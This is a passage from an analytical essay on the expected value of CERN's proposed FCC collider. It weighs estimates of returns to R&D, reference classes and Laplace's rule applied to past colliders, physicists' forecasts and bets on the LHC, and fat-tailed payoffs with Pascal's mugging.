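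Selection also affects estimates of how long research takes to be used. Jones and Summers cite one estimate of about 20 years between academic research and higher productivity in the industries that use it. Another study found an average of only six years between a patent application and the scientific papers that the invention directly built on. But that study started from patents, so its average leaves out research that nobody has used yet, such as the discovery of the Higgs boson.

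### What research returns on average

Measuring the return on all research together avoids having to predict which projects will succeed. Jones and Summers imagine that a country stops all research and development (R&D) for one year and then resumes where it left off. It saves a year's R&D spending, about 2.7% of GDP in the United States. But it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so its income is about 1.8% lower in every future year. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent loss is worth 0.018/0.05, or 36% of one year's GDP. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a return of $13.30 per dollar, equivalent to 67% a year.

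This calculation includes failed projects, basic research and benefits to other companies without tracing individual inventions. Its weakness is the assumption that all productivity growth comes from R&D. Some improvements come from workers who find better ways to do their jobs, and many inventions are useless until companies buy new machines. When Jones and Summers add the cost of those machines, the return falls to between $4.00 and $5.30. Their cautious overall estimate is about $5, though counting better health or benefits abroad can raise it above $20.

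Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied public spending separately. They identified major changes in the research budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War, excluded those that might have been responses to the economy, and tracked productivity for 15 years after each of the rest. When extra civilian spending raised the government's stock of R&D by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%. They found no clear effect for military research.

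In the December 2025 revision of *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that an extra dollar of civilian R&D capital adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output each year, after allowing for other public investment. At their preferred figure of $1.71, if knowledge loses 16% of its value a year and the discount rate is 7%, each dollar returns 1.71/(0.07 + 0.16), or $7.43. The 2023 version had a higher range, equivalent to $1.50 to $3.00 a year.

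Much of this evidence comes from the space race. Excluding NASA's budgets hardly changes most of the central estimates, but it makes them far less precise. This reliance on the space race is a slight problem given what Kantor and Whalley found, although their study covers manufacturing, while Fieldhouse and Mertens cover the whole business sector.

*Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Congressional Budget Office's two models. One treats research as a stock of capital that builds up slowly, while the other starts from the number and training of researchers and shows faster but less lasting gains. According to Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026), the team tested an extra $30 billion a year in R&D funding for ten years and counted the effects over 30 years. They estimated that each dollar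 would raise GDP by $3.57 if the government borrowed the money and by $3.82 if it raised taxes or cut other spending.

| Estimate | Spending covered | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Summers, simplest version | All American R&D | $13.30 |
| Jones and Summers, cautious version | All American R&D | About $5 |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Government civilian R&D | $6.09 to $9.13 |
| Campbell and colleagues | Extra federal R&D, over 30 years | $3.57 to $3.82 |

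These figures mostly leave out benefits to other countries. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, estimate that the worldwide return on American civilian research is about twice the domestic return. If European research benefits other countries to the same degree, CERN's member states would get only about half the benefit of the research they pay for.

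### One more collider

If these averages applied to the FCC-ee, its discounted cost of 20 billion francs would return 100 billion at $5 per dollar, about four times the benefits in CERN's own study. Jones and Summers offer a reason to apply them. If nobody can tell in advance which basic research will pay off, the return on additional projects may be close to the average. They also estimate the return on an extra dollar of R&D directly, using a model in which additional effort can bring diminishing returns, and get between $3.70 and $11.40.

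This method works better for a general increase in research budgets than for one machine. As with the supplier profits in CERN's study, a higher cost would automatically raise the calculated benefit. The method assumes that a franc spent on a collider produces as much useful knowledge as a franc spent on any other research, which is what the calculation is supposed to test.

The averages also contain very little information about colliders. If particle physics received 1% of research spending and returned nothing, the other 99% would need to return only $5.05 per dollar for the overall return to be $5. Most of the extra civilian spending in Fieldhouse and Mertens's data went to NASA, followed by medical research, and only about a third of civilian research spending was for basic research. Official statistics mostly record large research facilities as buildings and equipment instead of R&D,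 so much of the cost of a collider wouldn't appear in their measure. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* notes that studies of single programmes have the opposite problem, since they may not represent research in general.

People also have some idea which research is likely to pay off soon. In Jones and Summers's calculation, a delay of 20 years reduces the return on each dollar spent from $13.30 to $4.90. Extending their formula puts the return below $1 for delays longer than about 52 years. Most of the money for the FCC-ee would be spent around 2040, and most discoveries would come around 2055. A use that took another 50 years would therefore arrive 65 years after the spending and return about 50 cents per dollar. Jones and Summers chose a high discount rate of 5% to be cautious, and at 3% the return would stay above $1 for delays of up to about a century. Even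 so, an assessment should not assign the average return to a discovery whose uses are likely to take unusually long.

Past average returns may not continue. Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that their estimate covers the whole postwar period and that future returns could well differ. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) says researchers still have to answer basic questions, including how to establish what would have happened without a given investment. If governments paid for the FCC-ee by cutting other research that returns $5 per dollar, the collider would have to return more than $5 per dollar to leave society better off.

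## Forecasting discoveries without a clear precedent

Most of the research behind those average returns is outside particle physics, so past colliders look like a better guide to the next one. Supporters and critics of the FCC both cite these machines but reach opposite conclusions, partly because they group them differently.

### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis, and John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct, yet the first is a reason for him to stay at home and the second is a reason to go.

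Philosophers now call this the reference class problem. As Roth and Tolbert (2025) define it in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, it arises when a case belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and an outcome F is more common in one than in the other:

P(F | S₁) ≠ P(F | S₂).

If one class did contain the other, most people would use the smaller one. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The narrowest class for Smith is English people with tuberculosis, but if nobody has kept records of them, Reichenbach's advice doesn't help Smith choose between the two wider classes.

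Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem affects other accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which evidence should determine it. Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. A physicist could then state the chance of a discovery given that a collider belongs to some class, but there may be no single chance of a discovery.

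The problem is milder for people who make many forecasts. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict which patients will need to come back, and they disagree about several hundred people. The hospital can wait, count how many return, and correct whichever model was further off. Roth and Tolbert show that repeating this leaves two models that rarely disagree by much. The method needs many disputed cases, however, whereas there will be only one FCC.

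### Scoring the past colliders

In 2019 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Sabineblogging*, defended the idea of a larger collider. As far as he knew, every large increase in energy had revealed something new. He defined "new" loosely, as any result that conveys several bits of information, such as the mass of the Higgs boson. He thought at least one such increase should fail completely before physicists give up on higher energies.

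The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, a prominent critic of the FCC, replied below the post that with earlier colliders, physicists always had missing pieces to look for. The Standard Model is now complete, and she sees no reason to expect anything else below the Planck scale, the energy at which the present theory of gravity breaks down. The Planck scale is about 10¹⁹ GeV, or 100 trillion times the energy of the FCC-hh. In Scientific American's *Which Should Come First in Physics*, she accepts that a bigger collider could discover something, but thinks physicists have no plausible argument that it will.

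*Ultimate Colliders* (2023) counts 31 colliders that have operated. Most were not built to reach record energies. Since 1971, eight have at least doubled the highest energy previously available for their type of beam, excluding collisions between heavy nuclei. The table lists what they found, and *Searching for New Physics with the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) describes most of these results.

| Collider | First collisions | Energy | Main result | New fundamental particle? | One that accepted theory did not call for? |
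|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR (CERN) | 1971 | 62 GeV | Protons interact more readily at higher energies | No | No |
| SPEAR (US) | 1972 | 8 GeV | Charm quark, tau | Yes | Yes, the tau |
| PETRA (Germany) | 1978 | 46 GeV | Gluon | Yes | No |
| SPS collider (CERN) | 1981 | 630 GeV | W and Z bosons | Yes | No |
| Tevatron (US) | 1985 | 1,960 GeV | Top quark | Yes | No |
| LEP (CERN) | 1989 | 209 GeV | Three types of light neutrino; precise Z measurements | No | No |
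| HERA (Germany) | 1991 | 319 GeV | Inner structure of the proton | No | No |
| LHC (CERN) | 2009 | 13,600 GeV | Higgs boson | Yes | No |

Laplace's rule of succession turns a short record like this into a probability. It starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the record. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

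This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the estimate never reaches 0% or 100%.

All eight colliders pass Aaronson's loose test, which gives 9/10. Five found a new fundamental particle, which gives 6/10. Only SPEAR found one that accepted theory had not predicted, which gives 2/10. These figures also depend on which colliders are counted.

| Class | Machines | New fundamental particle | One that accepted theory did not call for |
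|---|---|---|---|
| Colliders that at least doubled the energy | 8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same, after SPEAR | 6 | 63% | 13% |
| All colliders up to 2023 | 31 | 18% | 6% |

So the same history supports any figure from 6% to 90%. Aaronson's claim also depends on what counts as a large step. TRISTAN, a Japanese collider that started in 1986, raised the energy of electron-positron collisions by about 40%. Physicists hoped it would find the top quark, but it found no new particles.

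Hossenfelder is right that the 60% doesn't carry over to the FCC-hh. *Hadron Colliders and Hadron Collider Physics Symposium* (2013) notes that the W, Z, top quark and Higgs boson were all expected, and no expected particles remain. Any new fundamental particle found at the FCC-hh would be one that the Standard Model doesn't require, so the last column is the relevant one.

But she can't get a probability close to zero from the record alone. Among the eight machines, perhaps only the ISR and HERA had no missing particle to look for. For two failures in two trials, Laplace's rule gives 25%, which is above zero only because the rule adds an imaginary success. With no such machines on record, it would give 50%, which reflects ignorance and isn't evidence for a collider.

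Supporters also dispute her account of the history. According to *Report of the Topical Group on Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2022), physicists began to consider a TeV-scale collider in the early 1960s, and the original motive for both that collider and the LHC was to explore a new range of energy. The specific targets became clearer later. If that is right, the lack of a target for a machine that would start in the 2070s is less unusual than it looks. But theorists eventually found strong arguments for the top quark and the Higgs boson, and nobody knows whether they will find a similarly strong argument for a target at the FCC-hh.

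### A different class for the FCC-ee

None of these energy steps is a good match for the FCC-ee, the machine the CERN Council would decide on in 2028. Its top energy of 365 GeV is a small fraction of the LHC's and only 1.75 times that of LEP, the highest-energy electron-positron collider so far.

Strassler (2024), in *CERN's Giant New Particle Accelerator*, compares the accelerator with the first stage of LEP, which studied the Z boson at energies below those of the Tevatron. *Story of a journey* (2010) describes a tradition of using proton colliders for discoveries and electron-positron colliders for precise measurements. SPEAR and PETRA are exceptions, since physicists discovered new particles at both of these electron-positron colliders.

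A class of precision machines might contain LEP, its American rival SLC, and PEP-II and KEKB, which studied particles containing bottom quarks. None of the four found a new fundamental particle, so Laplace's rule gives the next such machine a 1/6, or 17%, chance of finding one. LEP is in both this class and the table of energy steps because it more than tripled the energy of electron-positron collisions but stayed far below the Tevatron's energy. LEP may not be a close precedent for the FCC-ee, which would produce several hundred thousand times as many Z bosons.

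Counting new particles also undervalues precision machines. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (Mättig and Stöltzner, 2018) describes how LEP narrowed the search for the Higgs boson. Its direct searches ruled out a mass below 114.4 GeV, and the Higgs's tiny effects on the W and Z bosons implied a mass below 157 GeV if the Standard Model was correct. The LHC later found the Higgs at 125 GeV. The FCC-ee could guide a later machine in the same way, but only if there is something to find.

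### What physicists expected from the LHC

Many physicists wrote down their expectations for the LHC, so we can check them. *Towards the European strategy for particle physics*, a briefing book from 2006, called the discovery of the Higgs boson "or whatever takes its place" likely. It also looked forward to the exploration of supersymmetry, dark matter and extra dimensions. Physicists found the Higgs boson at the LHC in 2012 but have found none of the others there.

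The argument for the Higgs boson was unusually strong. Physicists call it a no-lose theorem, and Wulzer (2019), in *Behind the Standard Model*, explains how it works. Without a Higgs boson or a substitute, the calculated strength of collisions between W bosons grows with energy, roughly as (E/v)², where v is 246 GeV. The method of calculation breaks down when this reaches 16π². That happens at

E = 4πv ≈ 3,100 GeV.

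Something new had to appear below roughly that energy, which the LHC could reach. It might have been a Higgs boson or a new strong force.

Similar theorems had guaranteed that physicists would find either the W boson or something else, and later the top quark or something else. These theorems set only an upper limit on the energy at which the discovery would occur. Many physicists expected a much lighter top quark, and several colliders searched for it without success before the Tevatron found it. Wulzer points out that the discovery of the Higgs boson left no useful theorem of this kind. The only remaining one concerns gravity, and its upper limit is the Planck scale.

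Even a no-lose theorem doesn't guarantee a detection. In *No Higgs at the LHC*, van der Bij (2008) looked for ways the LHC could miss every sign of new physics, partly because such theorems had a bad record.

The argument for supersymmetry was of a different kind. In the Standard Model, quantum effects can add corrections to the square of the Higgs boson's mass that are more than 10³⁰ times as large as the measured value, and these have to cancel almost exactly. Many theorists thought such a cancellation "unnatural". Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner, would produce it automatically, provided the partners were light enough for the LHC to find. But a theory that needs such a cancellation is still consistent, so the argument rested on a judgement about plausibility and did not guarantee a discovery.

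### Published odds and bets

Mättig and Stöltzner emailed a questionnaire to about 15,000 particle physicists in August 2011, less than a year before CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. Of the 1,435 who replied, about 35% gave the LHC at most a 40% chance of finding the Standard Model Higgs boson, while 22% of the theorists and 15% of the experimenters gave it more than 80%. CERN's *A philosophical experiment* puts the average estimate at around 50%, almost the same as the average for finding new physics.

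As a group, then, physicists underestimated the chance that the LHC would find the Higgs boson and overestimated the chance that it would find new physics, which it hasn't so far. But some of the doubters may have expected a Higgs boson with slightly different properties. Only a tenth of the physicists surveyed replied, so the average for the whole field could differ.

Two physicists had published more detailed odds in 2008. Adam Falkowski's *What will the LHC discover* is partly a joke, with an entry for dragons, and Sean Carroll's *What Will the LHC Find?* is a little more serious. We can compare their forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the result, counting 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

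| | Falkowski | Carroll | Found so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson | 80% | 95% | Yes |
| Supersymmetry | 0.1% | 60% | No |
| Dark matter | 5% | 15% | No |
| New strong force | 20% | 5% | No |
| Brier score | 0.02 | 0.10 | |

Falkowski did better, almost entirely because of supersymmetry. Four related questions about one machine are too few to separate skill from luck, and he admitted that his dislike of the theory had lowered his estimate for it from 1% to 0.1%. The two lists are much closer on the broadest question. Falkowski gave a 50% chance to new particles beyond the Standard Model, and Carroll gave 50% to something that nobody had predicted, but neither has happened.

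Below Falkowski's list, the string theorist Luboš Motl put the chance of supersymmetry at about 60% and offered a bet. They agreed in principle that Falkowski would win $100 if the LHC didn't find supersymmetry and pay $10,000 if it did. At those stakes, the bet breaks even at a probability of about 1%. Falkowski could expect to gain about $90 by his own estimate, and Motl could expect to gain almost $6,000 by his. The bet showed that Falkowski thought the chance was below 1%, but it did little to support Motl's estimate of 60%, because Motl could expect to gain at any chance above 1%.

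A larger bet began in Copenhagen in 2000. In its final version, 20 physicists bet that supersymmetry would be discovered and 24 bet against it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016). Each loser owed a bottle of cognac. When the participants extended the deadline in 2011, everyone could change sides, but few did, according to Niels Bohr International Academy's *Supersymmetry bet settled at NBIA workshop* (2016). Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, lost a separate $1,000 bet, according to Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016).

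The LHC has not ruled out supersymmetry, since the partner particles it predicts could be too heavy for the collider to produce. This makes the theory hard to refute and weakens it as a basis for forecasts. The National reported that Nima Arkani-Hamed, a leading theorist who had placed a bet in Copenhagen on supersymmetry, said 30 years of thinking had not produced one prediction that experiments had confirmed.

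Physicists still disagree about what they can promise. In 2020 Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, and the theorist Gian Francesco Giudice gave dark matter as an example of a "guaranteed result" for a 100 TeV proton collider. They meant that the collider would either find or rule out a certain type of dark matter particle. Peter Woit, in *Do Particle Physicists Continue to Make Empty Promises?*, agreed with Hossenfelder that ruling out a type few people expect would not have the profound influence Gianotti and Giudice claimed. The physicist Alessandro Strumia commented that the collider couldn't even rule it out completely. Even a definite yes or no would be a much weaker guarantee than the one the LHC had.

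### Combining classes and opinions

A forecaster who has no good reference class can take a weighted average of the estimates from several poor ones. The classes above give a 20%, 13% and 6% chance that the FCC-hh finds a particle the Standard Model doesn't predict. Giving half the weight to the first and a quarter to each of the others produces an estimate of about 15%. The weights are a matter of judgement, but other people can see them and try their own.

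Another approach is to ask experts for their probabilities separately, before they can influence each other, and then pool the answers. The pooling rule can matter as much as the experts. Falkowski and Carroll gave supersymmetry probabilities of 0.1% and 60%, which average to 30%. Some forecasters prefer to convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the two odds, take the square root and convert back, which gives 3.7%. The ordinary average stays high as long as one expert is confident, while the odds method gives more influence to an expert who thinks something is almost impossible.

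Forecasters can also weight experts' judgments by their accuracy on test questions with known answers. This works well if the test questions resemble the real one, but deciding which questions do is again a choice of reference class. A physicist who is good at predicting how precisely the HL-LHC will measure the Higgs boson may be no better than anyone else at guessing whether dark matter particles are light enough to produce.

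The ranges experts give are usually too narrow. The decision researchers Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that would miss the true value only 2% of the time, and the ranges missed more than 40% of the time. Forecasters therefore often widen experts' ranges, preferably by an amount based on how often the same experts' earlier ranges missed. No such record exists for a collider, so the amount is partly a guess.

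### Breaking the FCC-ee forecast into steps

Splitting a question into parts often helps because some parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Strassler describes two main ways the FCC-ee could make a discovery. It could detect small deviations in the behaviour of known particles, caused by new particles too heavy or too rare for the LHC to find. Or it could produce new particles that are lighter than the Higgs boson and that the LHC has missed.

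The second possibility is more plausible than it may sound. Even if one in twenty Higgs bosons decays into unknown particles, the LHC could finish running without anyone noticing. Proton collisions produce so much debris that some decays are almost impossible to pick out. Strassler expects that if 1% of Higgs bosons decayed into a pair of new particles that each decayed into bottom quarks, the LHC would miss this and the FCC-ee would easily find it.

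Each probability in the table applies only if CERN builds the FCC-ee, the collider works as designed, and the steps above it in the same group have succeeded. The probabilities are invented to show the method.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy or rare new particles cause deviations large enough to measure | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| No other experiment establishes them first | 70% | 80% | 90% |
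| The FCC-ee establishes a deviation | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| **Discovery through a deviation** | **1%** | **8%** | **36%** |
| Light new particles exist that the FCC-ee could produce | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| No other experiment finds them first | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| The FCC-ee finds them | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| **Discovery of a light particle** | **0.3%** | **3%** | **19%** |
| **At least one discovery** | **1%** | **11%** | **48%** |

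Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in each group gives that group's probability of a discovery. If the two groups are independent and have probabilities a and b, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). In the middle column, that is 1 − 0.92 × 0.968, or 11%.

The final range, from 1% to 48%, is too wide to settle an argument about funding, but the table shows where the disagreement matters most. Varying only the two estimates of whether the particles exist from their low to their high values, with everything else held at its middle value, gives a total between 3% and 28%. Holding those two at their middle values and varying all the others gives a total between 6% and 20%. Physicists can improve most of the other estimates by simulating the detectors, but simulations can't establish whether the particles exist.

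A physicist who is optimistic about one step will often be optimistic about the rest, and multiplying the estimates compounds the shared error. The table also has no row for a discovery that nobody has thought of, so its total may be too low.

Forecasting discoveries also requires defining what counts as one. If the FCC-ee made 200 independent measurements and the Standard Model were exactly right, there would still be about a 42% chance that at least one result would land three or more standard deviations from its prediction. Physicists normally require five standard deviations to claim a discovery. That threshold makes such a false alarm very unlikely, but it also means that the machine could produce a hint of a real effect and never confirm it.

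Some physicists object to putting any number on these steps. When Motl commented that a collider below 500 GeV was very likely to find nothing new, Strassler replied that "likely" was a statement of probability for which Motl had no evidence. The objection applies equally to anyone who calls a discovery likely. It is a good reason to distrust a single number, though people who vote on the funding will probably still form an impression of the odds.

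### Forecasts that can be checked sooner

The FCC-ee would not finish until after 2060, so few people who forecast its discoveries today will be able to learn from the result. Forecasters can instead predict nearer events that bear on the same question, such as whether the HL-LHC will find a confirmed deviation from the expected behaviour of the Higgs boson by 2041, or whether a laboratory experiment will detect an electric dipole moment in the electron, a slight separation of charge that would be a sign of new particles.

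A positive result from another experiment would raise the chance that a new collider finds something more than a negative result would lower it, because each experiment is sensitive to only some kinds of new physics. Strassler notes that measuring the electron's dipole moment can reveal some types of heavy particles far beyond the LHC's range, but not others.

These forecasts need exact wording and a probability. In a comment below his 2020 post, Woit wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if CERN gave up on the 100 TeV proton collider in 2026 and turned to a muon collider or another machine of that family. Nobody can score that forecast fairly, because "wouldn't be surprised" could mean 20% or 80%, and in 2026 the CERN Council preferred an electron-positron collider but kept the proton collider (FCC-hh) as a later option.

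Timing is the main weakness of this approach. The HL-LHC starts in 2030, two years after the planned decision on the FCC-ee. Its results could show which physicists are good forecasters before a decision on the FCC-hh, but for the 2028 decision the only usable questions are about experiments already running and LHC data already recorded.

### Accuracy over years and decades

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. In tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, his team found forecasters who were consistently accurate, now known as superforecasters, but most of the tournament questions closed within about a year.

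There is much less evidence about longer periods. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts made decades ahead, at least on some subjects. However, nuclear status and borders rarely change, and the forecasters had dozens of countries to compare.

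Even short-term forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence have recently been badly wrong. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Many physicists made the opposite mistake with supersymmetry and expected too much, so forecasters can't correct for such errors by always expecting more or always expecting less.

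Skill on one-year questions may not carry over to 50-year ones, partly because small chances of upheaval add up. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that some development makes a forecaster's understanding of the subject obsolete. That understanding then has a 97% chance of still holding after one year but only a 22% chance after 50. A forecaster who ignores such developments will still do well on one-year questions, so the scores will hardly reveal the weakness.

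Superforecasters also improve by revising their estimates as news arrives and by learning from their mistakes. But a decision such as the one on the FCC-ee must be made before most of the news relevant to a 50-year forecast arrives, and the forecasters will have retired before they can learn how accurate they were. They may not even know the right question to ask yet. Strassler compares stating the goals of the FCC-hh today to asking the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in the 1950s to predict the main aims of the LHC.

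Discoveries in particle physics are easier to forecast than politics in one respect, because the particles don't change while physicists wait. If a new particle is within the FCC-ee's reach, it already exists, so in that respect a forecast for 2060 is no harder than one for next year. The long wait mainly makes it harder to predict what other experiments will have found by then and which questions physicists will still care about. Physicists don't know whether the particle exists because nobody has looked in the right place with a sensitive enough machine, and better forecasting methods can't make up for that.

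## Expected value when the possible payoff has no upper limit

Nobody can say how likely the FCC is to discover a new particle, let alone a particle that changes how people live. There is an argument that this hardly matters, because even a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can be worth more than a collider costs. It has four premises:

1. New physics might transform civilisation, for example by providing a new source of energy.
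2. The chance that a collider leads to this is above zero.
3. The payoff would be vast, with no known upper limit.
4. A project is worth its expected value.

The argument is that if all four premises are true, the collider is worth more than any price CERN could ask. Adrian Kent, a physicist better known for criticising how laboratories assess collider risks, accepts a mild version of this argument. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) writes that the benefits of a collider presumably include some small chance of an unforeseen discovery that greatly improves human life. Nobody can prove that this chance is zero, so the first two premises are hard to deny, but problems arise when someone puts numbers into the argument.

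### A payoff of 20 trillion francs

If the payoff is 20 trillion francs, about a fifth of what the world produces in a year, a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it has an expected value of 20 billion francs, equal to the FCC-ee's total discounted cost. At one in a million, the expected value falls to 20 million francs, and at one in a billion it falls to 20,000 francs.

The expected value depends on the guess about the odds, and we have no evidence for choosing among these three guesses. Falkowski and Carroll both knew the physics well, yet their estimates of the chance that the LHC would find supersymmetry differed by a factor of 600. The chance that an unknown particle will transform the economy is much harder to judge.

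A supporter who has to accept odds of one in a billion can still make the argument work by assuming a payoff of 20 quintillion francs, or about 200,000 years of the world's present output. But a payoff that large should be less likely than one of 20 trillion, and the premises don't include how much less. If each tenfold increase in the payoff makes it a hundred times less likely, each increase adds a tenth as much to the expected value as the one before, and the total stays modest. If each tenfold increase makes it only ten times less likely, every increase adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. The third premise is therefore not enough, because a payoff with no upper limit can still have a small expected value.

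### How fat the tail has to be

The Pareto distribution, which described cost overruns earlier, makes this exact. If the smallest possible payoff is m, the chance of a payoff above x is (m/x)^α. A lower α means a fatter tail. When α is above 1, the average payoff is

αm / (α − 1),

and when α is 1 or below, the average is infinite.

| α | Average payoff | Median payoff | Share of the average from the top 1% of outcomes | Share from the top one in a million |
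|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2m | 1.4m | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3m | 1.6m | 22% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 11m | 1.9m | 66% | 28% |
| 1 | Infinite | 2m | – | – |

The median hardly changes from row to row, so a typical project has a similar payoff whether the average is 2m or infinite. At α = 1.1, more than a quarter of the average comes from outcomes so rare that a record of a thousand past projects would almost certainly contain none of them.

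A fat tail alone is therefore not enough to support the case for the collider. At α = 1.5, the tail is fat by most standards, but the average payoff is only three times the minimum.

### What past innovations returned

Economists have measured this tail for inventions. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) compares eight data sets on what inventions and young technology companies earned, and estimates α separately for the most valuable part of each.

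| Innovations | Number | Share of value earned by the top 10% | α among the most valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| German inventions with long-lived patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| American inventions with long-lived German patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard's licensed patents | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Six universities' licensed patents | 350–466 | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups, first sample | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
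| Start-ups, second sample | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
| Technology companies new to the stock market | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs of the early 1980s | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Only the drugs have an α above 1. Taken literally, all the other sets have an infinite average.

This affects the usual way of dealing with risky research, which is to fund many projects and let the successes pay for the failures. With ordinary risks, funding a hundred times as many projects makes the average return ten times as predictable. At α = 1.5, the same improvement takes a thousand times as many. When α is below 1, the average never settles down, because sooner or later a new project outweighs most of the earlier ones put together.

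Scherer and colleagues calculated what $1,000 set aside in 1983 for each of 110 companies in the stock market sample would have become by the end of 1995. The total was about $535,000, slightly more than the $502,000 from putting the same money into the NASDAQ index. Three companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen) accounted for $208,000 of it. An investor who owned only the other 107 would have done much worse than the index.

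Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, draw two lessons for governments. A research programme shouldn't be judged a failure because most of its projects fail, and the total return depends heavily on luck even when there are many projects. The collider's supporters can use the first lesson to argue that a few disappointing machines prove little. The second weakens their case, because if luck still affects the total return from thousands of projects, it affects the return from a single collider even more.

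These data don't show that the average payoff is infinite, though. Scherer and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the payoff follows a bell curve, usually fits better than a Pareto. *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer 1996) had reached the same conclusion from some of the same kinds of data. A log-normal tail can be very fat, but it eventually thins out fast enough for the average to be finite. The German estimate of 0.87 is based on 81 inventions, too few to show much about payoffs with odds of one in a million. The figures also measure what owners and investors earned, not the benefits to everyone else that the case for a collider depends on.

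Nobody has similar data for basic research. Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, used box-office takings as a stand-in, reasoning that films also depend on talent, investment and luck. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* took $868 million, almost 40 times as much as the film in hundredth place. Over 18 years of releases, they found an α of about 1.5. They conclude that any assessment of research over a period with only a few major discoveries is bound to be unreliable. That seems right, even if films are an odd substitute for physics. But if research had the same α as films, its average return would be finite and fairly ordinary.

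### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

If the average payoff really were infinite, expected value would give strange advice, as mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 francs if heads comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 1 franc to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), and the number of possible endings is unlimited, so the expected value is infinite. A player who follows expected value should therefore pay any price to play. Yet half of all games pay 2 francs, and few people would pay even 50 francs to play.

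The game has the same tail as a Pareto distribution with α = 1, since each doubling of the prize halves the chance of winning at least that much. Its expected value is infinite only if the prize has no limit. If the bank has only a trillion francs, the expected value is about 41 francs.

The same is true of the collider. Suppose its discoveries are always worth at least 1 billion francs, α is 1, and the payoff is capped at the same implausibly high 20 quintillion francs as before. The expected value is then about 25 billion francs, not far above the cost. With the German patents' α of 0.87, it would be about 160 billion. Both sums are large but finite, and a government would still have to argue about which α and minimum payoff to use.

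In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a stranger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something worth far more tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger asks Pascal how likely the promise is to be kept, then raises the reward until its value multiplied by that probability exceeds the value of the wallet's contents, and Pascal hands the wallet over.

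A collider is a far better prospect than the mugger, who has no track record, because physicists have made discoveries that changed the world. But someone who responds to odds of one in a billion by raising the payoff to 20 quintillion francs is doing what the mugger does. Choosing the payoff after the odds can make the expected value whatever the speaker needs.

### Four ways to respond

The simplest response is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can be worth. With a ceiling of 20 trillion francs, a one-in-a-million chance is never worth more than 20 million, however large the promised payoff. But someone has to choose the ceiling, and raising it to 20 quadrillion makes the same chance worth up to 20 billion, which is enough to justify the collider again. A ceiling also makes people oddly cautious when the outcomes at stake are already close to it. If 10,000 prosperous years for humanity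 are worth nearly the maximum, a billion prosperous years are worth barely more, and it would be right to refuse a near-certain billion if accepting it slightly raised the risk of losing the 10,000.

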